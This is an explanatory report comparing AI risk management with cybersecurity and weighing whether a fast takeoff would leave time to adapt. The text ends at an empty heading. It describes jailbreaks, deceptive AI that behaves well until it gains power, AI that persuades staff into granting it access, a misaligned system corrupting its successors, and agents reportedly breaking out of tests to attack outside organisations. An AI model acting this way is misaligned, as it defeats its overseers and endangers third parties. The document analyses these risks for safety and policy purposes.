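# Can AI risks be handled like cybersecurity problems, or would a fast takeoff leave no time?

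## What does it mean to handle AI risk like cybersecurity, and what is a fast takeoff?

AI safety studies how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. Criminals could use AI to break into computer networks or to get help with a biological weapon. AI systems can also malfunction, and in the worst scenarios they operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. People who agree on these risks can still disagree about how they will unfold. Some expect a long run of failures, most of them survivable, with a repair after each one, which is roughly how computer security has worked for decades. Others expect a period, perhaps only months long, in which AI systems improve so fast that every repair is out of date before anyone can finish it.

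One example is the jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. When somebody finds one today, the developer can patch it in the next version. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, compares how developers could handle jailbreaks under slow and fast AI progress. If AI improves slowly, they can keep finding and fixing them. If it improves very fast, they might have to close every such gap before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely before a fix was ready.

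### The adaptation model

The first expectation supports an adaptation model, in which society handles AI risks as it handles security flaws, by tolerating some failures, learning from them and repairing the damage. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) makes this comparison explicitly. A whole field grew up to protect the early internet, with encryption protocols, technical standards, monitoring systems and emergency response teams. No single policy or company did this alone. The field never eliminated the risk, but reduced it enough for people to build their lives and businesses on digital infrastructure. OpenAI wants something similar for AI, and wants national governments to promote it.

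The goal of such an effort is resilience, the capacity of a society or system to absorb harm, recover and adjust. Resilience is needed because the available safeguards all have limits, so some incidents will probably get through, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts.

OpenAI also describes two schools of thought. One regards AI as "normal technology" that will spread much as the printing press and the internet did, giving people a chance to adjust. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who set out that view in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reject fast-takeoff scenarios altogether. The other school expects AI far beyond human ability to develop and spread at unprecedented speed. In that case, OpenAI says, ordinary regulation may not do much either, and governments would have to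 coordinate far more closely. It recommends building the cybersecurity-style ecosystem in both cases. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how much an ecosystem that works largely by responding could do with hardly any time to respond.

### How current AI systems work

Much of the argument about speed depends on a few technical facts. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many layers of connected simple processing units. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. An algorithm sets the weights during training by running huge quantities of text, images or other data through the network and adjusting the weights when the output is wrong. The result is a model, and for practical purposes the weights are the model, since anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run it.

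This complicates the comparison with software. A programmer can often trace an ordinary bug to particular lines of code, but even the developers of a trained model understand its inner workings poorly. Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They cannot recall those copies, whereas a company can update a model that runs on its own servers.

Training an AI model and running it, which is called inference, both take a lot of computing power, or "compute". Training compute limits how capable a new model can be, while inference compute limits how many copies can run at once and how long each can work on a problem. Inference compute has become more important because newer "reasoning" systems use extra compute to work through intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes recent gains as coming increasingly from this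 extra computation and from further training after the initial run, and less from model size alone.

Part of that further training is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, something scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that AI research has some of the same advantage, because a system can change some code, run the experiment and see whether the result improved. Feedback in biology is slower and noisier.

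*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and interacts with its surroundings, with little or no human oversight. An agent might, for instance, create files, act on the web or delegate work to other agents. Agents matter to both sides of the debate because they can do harm without a person operating them, and because they could allow AI to take over research work.

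Researchers usually measure AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare systems. Any single benchmark covers a narrow range and stops being informative once the best systems solve nearly all of it. A capability index tries to address this by combining scores from many benchmarks into one number. Economists of AI progress tend to use the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI. The index is convenient but has known flaws. For example, current systems can pass difficult examinations and then fail at something basic, and a single number hides that.

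### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term even when humans still do almost all of the work and the gains soon fade, while other authors reserve it for a process that AI has taken over completely. The broad usage is more helpful here because it doesn't assume the loop is strong. Engineers, for example, have long used computers to design better computers without setting off anything dramatic.

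A strong loop could lead to an intelligence explosion, an idea that goes back to a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the phrase for something much stronger, AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Suppose a system's capability doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would fit inside two years. If every doubling took a full year, capability would still grow enormously but would never reach infinity.

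No physical process can follow the first curve to its end, and Ord is not sure that anybody in the field thinks AI would, but the curve can still describe part of AI's progress. From here on, "intelligence explosion" has Chan and colleagues' weaker sense. Three years of progress in three months would count, even if progress then stopped. Arguments against infinite growth don't rule out such a jump, which would be enough to disrupt any plan for fixing problems.

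The danger in such a jump depends heavily on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The Singapore Consensus includes behaviour, goals and values in its definition, and says current work concentrates on behaviour. In ordinary computer security, a person attacks through flawed software, but a misaligned AI system could itself act against the people trying to fix it. Ord warns that if AI systems are also doing the research, one misaligned system might deliberately corrupt all of its successors.

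### Timelines, takeoff speed and concentration

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence, to AI far beyond human ability, or artificial superintelligence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines the first as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, and the second as AI that can do any cognitive work far beyond human level. Here, a fast takeoff means one that lasts months or less. People in older debates called this "foom" or a hard takeoff. Some authors define "fast" much more narrowly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose categories Kokotajlo quotes in a historical study for the research group AI Impacts, used "fast" for minutes to days, "moderate" for months or years, and "slow" for decades or centuries.

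How long a takeoff lasts is separate from when it begins. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are called timelines, and people often take "slow takeoff" to mean that nothing much will happen for a long time. A commenter on the essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* gives a counterexample. Suppose superintelligence requires a training run of 10^34 computing operations, and AI able to transform the economy requires 3 × 10^33. Both might be a long way off, but the gap between them is only a factor of about three, and developers might cross it in a year, so the takeoff would be short despite long timelines.

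The essay goes further and suggests that a smooth takeoff might well finish at an earlier date than an abrupt one. If moderately capable AI is useful, developers immediately use it to help build the next generation. An abrupt takeoff is more plausible if AI contributes little to its own development until late, and in that case the takeoff may take longer to start.

A takeoff can also be concentrated, meaning that one company, country or AI system pulls far ahead of the rest. Speed makes this more likely. A three-month lead is small at an ordinary pace, but if those three months contain several years' worth of progress, it becomes a lead of several years. But speed doesn't determine concentration. Rivals that copy each other's techniques, as they do now, could go through a fast takeoff more or less together, and a company with far more computing power than anyone else could dominate a slow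 one. Concentration would make it harder to adapt even when there is plenty of time, since defenders outside the leading project would have to work with weaker tools.

Smoothness is separate from speed. Very fast progress can still follow a predictable curve, and progress that is slow on average can come in sudden jumps. When progress is smooth, developers can at least test a safety measure on one system with some confidence that it will work on the next.

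### How slow is a slow takeoff?

In 2018, alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the best-known definition of slow takeoff, which is based on economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. The world economy currently doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which is a little under 3 percent growth a year. A four-year doubling means about 19 percent growth a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 percent.

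Christiano argues that impressive inventions usually have slightly less impressive predecessors. If someone can build an AI system that doubles the economy in a year, someone could probably have built a somewhat worse one earlier, and it would already have been very valuable. Kokotajlo searched the historical record for exceptions, meaning times when world output doubled without an earlier doubling in at most four times as long. He found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, and the older one, which coincides with the beginnings of agriculture, rests on very sparse records. So a takeoff faster than Christiano's "slow" would be almost unprecedented. That is some evidence against it, but not a lot, because we can learn little about machines that can do research from estimates of Stone Age output.

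The definition of slow takeoff allows surprisingly fast change. The four-year doubling may end just as the one-year doubling begins, in which case the world economy quadruples in five years. The researcher Tom Davidson modelled a scenario of roughly this kind. In his forecast, as summarised in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, counted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. CeSIA reports that Christiano compared slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. If that revolution took about 150 years, it would take between 1.5 and 15 years at that pace.

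Output is also an awkward measure of takeoff speed. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes how AI could advance gradually while making up only a small part of the economy. Total output would barely change until AI's share was large, and then it would rise sharply. That would count as fast under Christiano's test, even if engineers had watched the technology improve for years. People also disagree about what "slow" means. Another commenter on the terminology essay observes that it means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. A sensible remedy from that discussion is to give the takeoff's expected duration and say where it starts and ends.

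Handling AI risks like cybersecurity problems takes time, because someone has to notice a failure, find a repair and get it to the people at risk. A fast takeoff removes that time. It could also remove the chance to learn from milder failures. If each new model is a large leap beyond the last, as Ord warns, society never sees what goes wrong with the systems in between. A takeoff of three or four years is harder to judge, because some repairs take much less time than that and others take much more.

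## How does cybersecurity cope with attacks it cannot prevent?

Writing a software patch often takes less time than installing it on every machine that needs it. Installation can take months, and some machines never get the patch. Security teams therefore don't expect to remove every flaw before an attacker can use it. They fix the most urgent flaws first and set up their systems to limit the damage an attacker can do after getting past one defence.

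### The repair cycle

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody make a computer do things its owner never allowed, and an exploit is a working method for using it. The repair cycle is the time from the discovery of such a flaw to the point where most of the people exposed to it have protection. When all goes well, it runs like this:

1. A researcher finds the flaw.
2. The researcher reports it privately to the vendor (the company or project that makes the software), so that attackers don't hear of it.
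3. The vendor writes and tests a fix, or patch.
4. The vendor publishes the patch, and the flaw gets an entry in a public catalogue, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE).
5. Users install the patch.

Any of these steps can fail. An attacker may find the flaw first. Security specialists call a flaw that the software's developers and users don't know about a "zero-day". *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of Stuxnet, an American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility that used four zero-days in Windows.

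Private reporting only works if the recipient has time to read the reports. Many vendors run programmes that pay researchers for them, but some of these programmes have closed because the backlog grew too large. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* names those run by cURL, a data-transfer tool, and by the bug-bounty company HackerOne.

The vendor may then be slow to write a fix, or the fix may break something else. If the vendor has stopped supporting the product, there may be no fix at all. Once a fix is published, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, work out what changed, and build an exploit against everybody who hasn't updated yet.

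The last step is installing the patch, which is harder in a hospital than on a phone. The hospital has to know which of its machines run the affected software, check that the patch doesn't disrupt clinical systems, coordinate with suppliers and find a time when each machine can be out of use. BTW Media makes this point about England's National Health Service (NHS), where installation went badly wrong in 2017.

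### WannaCry

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft published a fix for a critical Windows flaw that could let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer remotely. WannaCry struck 59 days later, on 12 May. It was a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, and it carried ransomware, which locks a computer and demands payment to unlock it. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), which focuses on the NHS.

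NHS Digital, the service's technology body, sent critical alerts in March and April telling NHS organisations to install the patch. But the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had done so. NHS Digital had inspected 88 of the 236 hospital trusts before the attack and none of them had passed, but it had no power to make them act.

Most of the NHS devices that WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. Their owners could have protected them by installing a patch at any time in the two months before the attack. Only a minority ran Windows XP, the unsupported system that people often blame for the attack.

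The attack disrupted at least 80 trusts. The worm infected 34 of them and locked their devices, while most of the others shut down their systems as a precaution and went back to pen and paper. It also infected 603 other NHS organisations, nearly all of them GP practices. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true total at more than 19,000. Five hospital trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere, although 20 of the 25 infected acute trusts kept treating urgent cases throughout the weekend.

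Luck helped a lot. On the first evening, a security researcher found and activated a kill switch that stopped the worm from locking more devices. The attack also came on a Friday, just before most GP practices closed for the weekend.

When the National Audit Office investigated, the Department of Health did not know what the disruption had cost the NHS. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, puts the combined worldwide economic harm from WannaCry and NotPetya at more than $10 billion in *The Digital Security Equilibrium*, an essay for the Blavatnik School of Government. He attributes WannaCry to North Korea; NotPetya was a Russian operation the following month. That is a lot of damage for six weeks, but it was survivable, and organisations could fix their systems afterwards.

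### How fast are attackers and defenders now?

Recent estimates of how quickly attackers exploit flaws seem to contradict each other. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimate from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, that the mean time to exploit was minus 7 days in 2025, meaning that attackers began using a flaw on average a week before the vendor released a patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. But *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) finds a median of 80 days from the CVE entry to known exploitation for flaws that attackers began to exploit in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025.

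Both figures can be right, because a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months will pull a mean down sharply but barely move a median, and the two companies start counting from different events. Garrity's data also show that attackers were already using 23 percent of the exploited flaws on or before the day the CVE entry appeared. That share overstates the number of true zero-days, because some vendors publish a warning before the entry exists, as Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine in *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*.

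Even instant patching would come too late for roughly a quarter of exploited flaws, but defenders have more than two months to patch about half. These figures exclude the great majority of flaws, which attackers never seem to exploit. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck, Garrity's company, recorded only 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 newly published ones.

Meanwhile, defenders have become slower at fixing flaws. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives a median of 43 days for organisations to fix a known exploited flaw completely, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations completely fixed only 26 percent of such flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent, so the 43-day median presumably covers only completed fixes. The data run to November 2025 and mostly predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw-finding.

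According to Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, his company, Qualys, supplied more than a billion repair records behind some of Verizon's numbers. These records count each occurrence of a flaw separately. By that measure the median repair took 9 days, the same as before, but 35 percent of occurrences were still open after 28 days, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. Verizon's figure is higher, at 43 days, probably because of the last few machines in each organisation.

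Abbasi attributes this to volume. Organisations repaired more than ever, but the number of occurrences had grown almost eightfold in four years, from 69 million to 527 million. He concludes that extra staff and better procedures cannot close the gap, and that repair must be automated. Qualys sells vulnerability management software, so he has an interest in that conclusion, though the growth in workload is hard to dispute.

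Instead of patching everything faster, defenders can treat fewer flaws as urgent. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to set their patching deadlines by risk. The factors include whether the flaw is exposed to the public, whether attackers already use it, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them control of the system, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). Agencies have three days to deal with the worst flaws. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA examined, only 1 percent of flaws fell into that group, and 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade. A three-day deadline is realistic for such a small share of flaws, but only if a patch exists.

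### What protects a system before the patch arrives?

Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't give an attacker access to everything. In the WannaCry attack, for example, NHS organisations that had missed the patch would still have escaped infection if they had managed their internet-facing firewalls properly, according to the National Audit Office.

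Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objects to the popular saying that attackers need only one vulnerability while defenders have to be perfect. Gaynor argues that it divides all systems into secure and insecure ones, and that no large system would count as secure because all of them have flaws. An intruder usually has to get through several stages, such as entering the network, gaining more access, and reaching something valuable. If each of three layers stops 90 percent of attempts and the layers fail independently, one attempt in a thousand gets through. In practice they often share a weakness, such as an administrator's password that opens all three, and then the protection is much weaker than this calculation implies.

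The principle of least privilege limits the damage an attacker can do by giving each person and program only the access their work requires. Somebody who steals a hospital receptionist's password can read the appointment book but can't delete the hospital's records.

Backups let an organisation restore its data without paying a ransom, but Kutscher describes ransomware groups that now destroy backups before making their demands. He advises keeping backups outside the organisation's main login system, on storage that nobody can alter. Recovery seems to work fairly often, since 69 percent of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data didn't pay, although some of them may have accepted the loss.

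Incident response starts once somebody notices an intrusion. The team isolates the affected machines, removes the attacker, restores the systems and finds out how the attacker got in. Teams need to practise this. The Department of Health had a response plan before WannaCry but had never tested it locally, so on the day nobody was sure who was in charge. Many organisations had lost their email, and staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones.

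Some stages of an attack are already too fast for people to interrupt. Criminal groups often specialise, so that one breaks in and another takes over to do the damage. According to Kutscher, the median time between break-in and handover was more than eight hours in 2022. By 2025 it was 22 seconds, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A human response team can't act in 22 seconds, but access restrictions set up beforehand still work because they don't depend on anyone reacting in time.

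### Why has there been no catastrophe?

Warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" were common around 2010, but no such attack has happened. Martin gives three reasons, which he collectively calls the digital security equilibrium.

One way is to avoid handing human safety over entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed in August 2023, many flights were cancelled, but every plane already in the air landed safely, using backup communications and manual flying. Similarly, trains should stop if the signals fail. A hacker can therefore cause chaos in transport without causing mass casualties. Healthcare is the exception. Martin cites a University of Minnesota estimate that ransomware attacks on hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients in the United States from 2016 to 2021.

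Cybersecurity also copes because few actors have the most destructive tools. Almost anyone can carry out a basic attack, but an operation like Stuxnet takes skilled people, covert infrastructure and years of preparation. The governments that can manage it also weigh the consequences. Martin gives the example of China, which American officials believe could attack critical infrastructure in the United States but probably wouldn't outside a serious crisis, most likely over Taiwan.

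Martin's remaining reason is that defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Attackers scan the internet for unpatched machines, and defenders can run the same scans and warn the owners. Both sides win some of these contests, and he thinks neither has ever had comprehensive superiority.

Not everyone agrees with that last judgement. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* describes a systemwide advantage for attackers that has lasted for decades. More recent research from Aspen Digital suggests that defenders may be gaining, especially in the security of software itself. Verizon's figures are consistent with this, because software can become more secure even as patching slows. Martin's explanation doesn't require defenders to match attackers, because defenders can lose quite often without a catastrophe if safety doesn't depend on computers alone and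 the most capable attackers hold back.

Patching therefore deserves only part of the credit. Pilots who can fly manually and governments that fear retaliation also limit the harm from attacks, and neither depends on fixing software flaws. People who cite the internet's survival as proof that finding and fixing flaws works are probably giving that evidence too much weight.

Martin thinks the restriction on access is the one AI weakens most. In his view, AI makes attacks cheaper and easier and improves some of them, but it doesn't create magical new weapons. Powerful tools could then reach terrorist groups, which would be less restrained than governments. He sees a precedent in Pegasus, spyware of a quality once associated with the most capable states, which the Israeli company NSO Group sold to a wide range of customers.

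He is less worried about the rest of the equilibrium. Keeping humans able to override machines is a choice, and so far he finds the signs encouraging. Defensive tools should keep up as long as governments and security companies continue investing in them. AI's effect also depends on what was holding an attacker back. The Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* points out that automation would make little difference to attackers who already have the means but fear retaliation. The larger change would come from groups that want to attack but lack the skill.

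### Does more investment help attackers or defenders?

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that when attackers and defenders use the same tools, better tools tend to favour the attacker if both sides are making little effort and the defender if both are already making a lot.

A partial defense can be like a wall that covers half of a border, which is nearly useless because the attacker walks around it. Doubling the wall's length makes it far more than twice as effective. Until the defender has covered nearly everything, the attacker can concentrate on the remaining gaps.

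For software, they model a race to find zero-days. Suppose a system contains N flaws, the attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. The expected number of useful flaws is

$$E[S] = \min(N, A) \cdot \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

The number of useful flaws the attacker can expect is the number it finds multiplied by the chance that the defender missed any particular one. In a system with ten flaws, if both sides make equal efforts and each finds two, the defender has missed 80 percent, so the attacker expects 1.6 useful flaws. This rises to a peak of 2.5 when each finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and to zero at ten, because the defender has then found every flaw.

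The result depends on some strong assumptions. In the model, the two sides search independently, the number of flaws found rises in proportion to effort, and nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which may happen if they use similar automated tools. But developers keep adding new flaws as they change their software, so defenders only win in the long run if they can find flaws faster than developers create them.

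There is little evidence of where real software lies on this curve. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports some older figures from the security researcher Katie Moussouris, which put the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find at 9 percent in young software and 0.8 percent in mature products. If overlap here means the share of attackers' finds that defenders also have, attackers would keep at least nine in ten of the flaws they find. In the model, that is well within the range where extra effort by both sides helps the attacker.

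The kind of tool also matters. Modelling by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) suggests that tools that only speed up the search for flaws help defenders, because testers can find most of the available flaws, perhaps before the software is released. A more creative tool that keeps finding new kinds of flaw could do more harm than good, because there would always be more to find and somebody would have to fix every one.

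The model also leaves out the time it takes to install patches. In the model, a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender discovers it, as if every computer were patched that day. WannaCry used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Even if software companies find nearly all their own flaws, attackers can still succeed against organisations that are slow to update. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses these organisations, which it calls trailing-edge organisations. They could be worse off for a while even as the best-defended companies become safer, because each discovery means another patch to install.

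### What adaptation needs

Together, these cases suggest five conditions for handling a risk by finding and repairing failures. The list is this report's own, not a standard one in the field.

1. *Failures are survivable.* WannaCry cancelled thousands of appointments, but the hospitals were still there the following week to install the patch.
2. *Somebody notices them.* A repair can't begin while the flaw, or the intruder, remains hidden.
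3. *A repair exists and holds.* Microsoft could write a patch that closed the flaw, and the worm could not get around it.
4. *The repair spreads in time.* Most of those exposed have to receive it before the harm becomes severe. The NHS had 59 days and needed more.
5. *Defenders have tools as good as the threat's.* Otherwise attackers keep finding gaps that defenders can't see.

Cybersecurity meets none of these completely. It comes closest on survival, apart from the deaths in hospitals, and much of that success comes from the safeguards outside computing that Martin describes.

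Detecting intrusions is much less reliable. In 48 percent of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim first learned of the problem from somebody outside the organisation. Espionage cases went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, and some intruders using a program called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days, so by the time they look, they have lost the record of how such an intruder got in.

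BRICKSTORM also routinely survives restarts and standard clean-up, so a repair may appear to have worked when it hasn't. Many attacks also don't rely on a software flaw that could be patched. People played some part in 62 percent of the breaches in Verizon's data, for example by making a mistake or falling for a deception. Training helps a bit, but employees can still believe a convincing phone call.

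A large bank can buy nearly any tool its attackers have, while a small clinic may not have a single security specialist. Defenders as a group can therefore be well equipped and still leave many people exposed.

The most persistent failure is that repairs do not reach every affected system. Abbasi calculates that 9 percent of the known exploited flaws in his records, about 47 million separate occurrences, have no near-term prospect of repair. Some devices are so old that their makers no longer issue patches. Routers and other equipment at the edge of a network are a particular problem, and in 2026 CISA issued a separate directive about unsupported ones. Owners of unsupported devices can only replace them, isolate them or accept the risk.

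## What is the case for handling AI risks as they arise?

Cybersecurity works tolerably well even though the work of fixing flaws never ends. There are three well-known arguments that people can manage much of the danger from AI in a similar way, each starting from a different premise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change the world slowly, even if the technology itself improves quickly. OpenAI thinks each new system will be similar enough to the last for developers to learn from experience. Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and their co-authors think restrictions on AI will become harder to enforce, so society will have to adapt. A fast takeoff would cause problems for all three arguments, but at different steps in the reasoning.

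### AI as normal technology

In their April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which can require new laws and new ways of organising work. They accept that methods could improve suddenly, but think the other stages would still take time.

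Electricity is Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent. Its productivity benefits took nearly 40 years to show up after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their factories around production lines and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same lag with AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

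Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 systems that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, for example in criminal justice and insurance, and found that most used statistical techniques that are decades old. Complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A tool from the medical software company Epic seemed good at predicting sepsis when the company tested it, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected cases that doctors had already recognised.

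Products that act in the physical world also take longer to improve. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, and losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better technology allows more driving and more driving provides better data. That loop has taken more than two decades, because safety limits how much driving a company can risk at each step.

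### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor connect these delays to safety by distinguishing an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. In the usual story about losing control of AI, systems gain power as they become more capable, then use it to escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they want to stop it from turning into power by having people and institutions decide what AI systems can access and what they may do. People who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment.

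Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be much more capable than people with their own AI tools. Chess is an exception because fast calculation decides the game. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting geopolitical events, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They give little weight to persuasion experiments with small stakes, such as getting someone to donate a £20 bonus to charity. Their case depends especially on the prediction about persuasion, because an AI that could talk employees into giving it access would get around many of the controls they recommend.

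Most of those controls come from other fields. Besides least privilege, they suggest audits, continuous monitoring, reversible actions, fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers that automatically stop a system when it crosses a set limit. Financial markets introduced new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

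Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the AI model. Suppose a criminal uses AI to collect public information about an employee and write a persuasive email to trick them into revealing a password. The model can't distinguish this request for an email from one made by a marketing department. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training can catch the email regardless of who or what wrote it. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor think training models to refuse harmful requests can deter casual attackers but can't be the primary defence.

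Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same outside defences to help if an AI system is itself misaligned. They also argue that organisations give important work only to systems that have already proved reliable in less important work. A robot that steals paperclips because somebody told it to fetch some as quickly as possible would never be given more important work. This argument is convincing for clumsy systems but much less so for deceptive ones, because a system that behaves well until it has power would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a system's internals and that better AI also helps to detect deception. It is an open question whether detection will improve as fast as deception.

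### Why not restrict AI instead?

The main alternative to resilience is nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people and organisations can get powerful AI. Governments could require licences, control exports of hardware or ban developers from publishing model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits would be very hard to enforce. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would need increasingly intrusive surveillance.

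They also think nonproliferation would make society more fragile. If thousands of applications depend on the same few models, a flaw in one model exposes every application built on it, much as worms could spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows. A society that relies on keeping AI scarce is also badly prepared if somebody steals a model's weights. And defenders would lose access to useful tools that determined attackers could still build for themselves.

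If superintelligence is coming, it might make sense for governments to put AI under the control of a few closely supervised organisations. But if AI is a normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor think the greater danger comes from people and companies using it to exploit or dominate others, and that concentrating control would make this worse. They don't believe governments can resolve this dilemma by estimating probabilities, because there are no comparable past events to calculate from and no precise models of the risk.

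They therefore prefer measures that would help in either case, such as early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and incentives for defenders to adopt AI. They also favour more competition and the open release of models, though they admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course, but changing course is hard with open releases because nobody can take them back.

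### Why do they reject a fast takeoff?

Their main reason is that better methods still have to go through slow product development and adoption. They are less sure how fast the methods themselves will improve. They suspect that AI researchers crowd around popular ideas, and point out that the field neglected neural networks for decades. They concede that recursive self-improvement might speed up progress in methods without limit. But AI already helps to build AI, so they expect its share of the work to grow gradually.

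In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain why they say little about recursive self-improvement. They think the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are mostly outside the AI system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though better technology exists and the delay has been very expensive. Their forecast of slow change therefore doesn't depend on AI capabilities hitting a limit, and they say a disappointing new model shouldn't persuade anyone of their view.

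They add in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong, not slightly off. But for recursive self-improvement, the case that most worries their critics, the framework offers little beyond general resilience and a willingness to reconsider.

They have become more cautious about safety since 2025, when they wrote that controlling AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Their newsletter published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* in September 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of tests and attacked outside organisations. The essay describes the security of AI agents as "not a solved problem". It argues that known methods would have prevented the most prominent incident, but that control will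 keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest enough in it. It also calls for AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, Narayanan again predicted that the AI transformation would take decades. If it took only a year or two, he said, ordinary policies such as retraining workers would be useless because they could not take effect in time. He thinks such policies can work, but that governments have to get faster. Researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to catch up with the effects of social media.

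Software engineering is his best evidence. He says AI already writes most of the code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone has checked and takes responsibility for. So far, AI has mainly reduced the work of writing code. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, asked what would stop AI from taking over much of the rest in the next three, five or ten years. The employment figures don't resolve that question, but they do show that AI can improve greatly at one task while people keep doing most of the work around it, at least for a while.

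### Learning from each release

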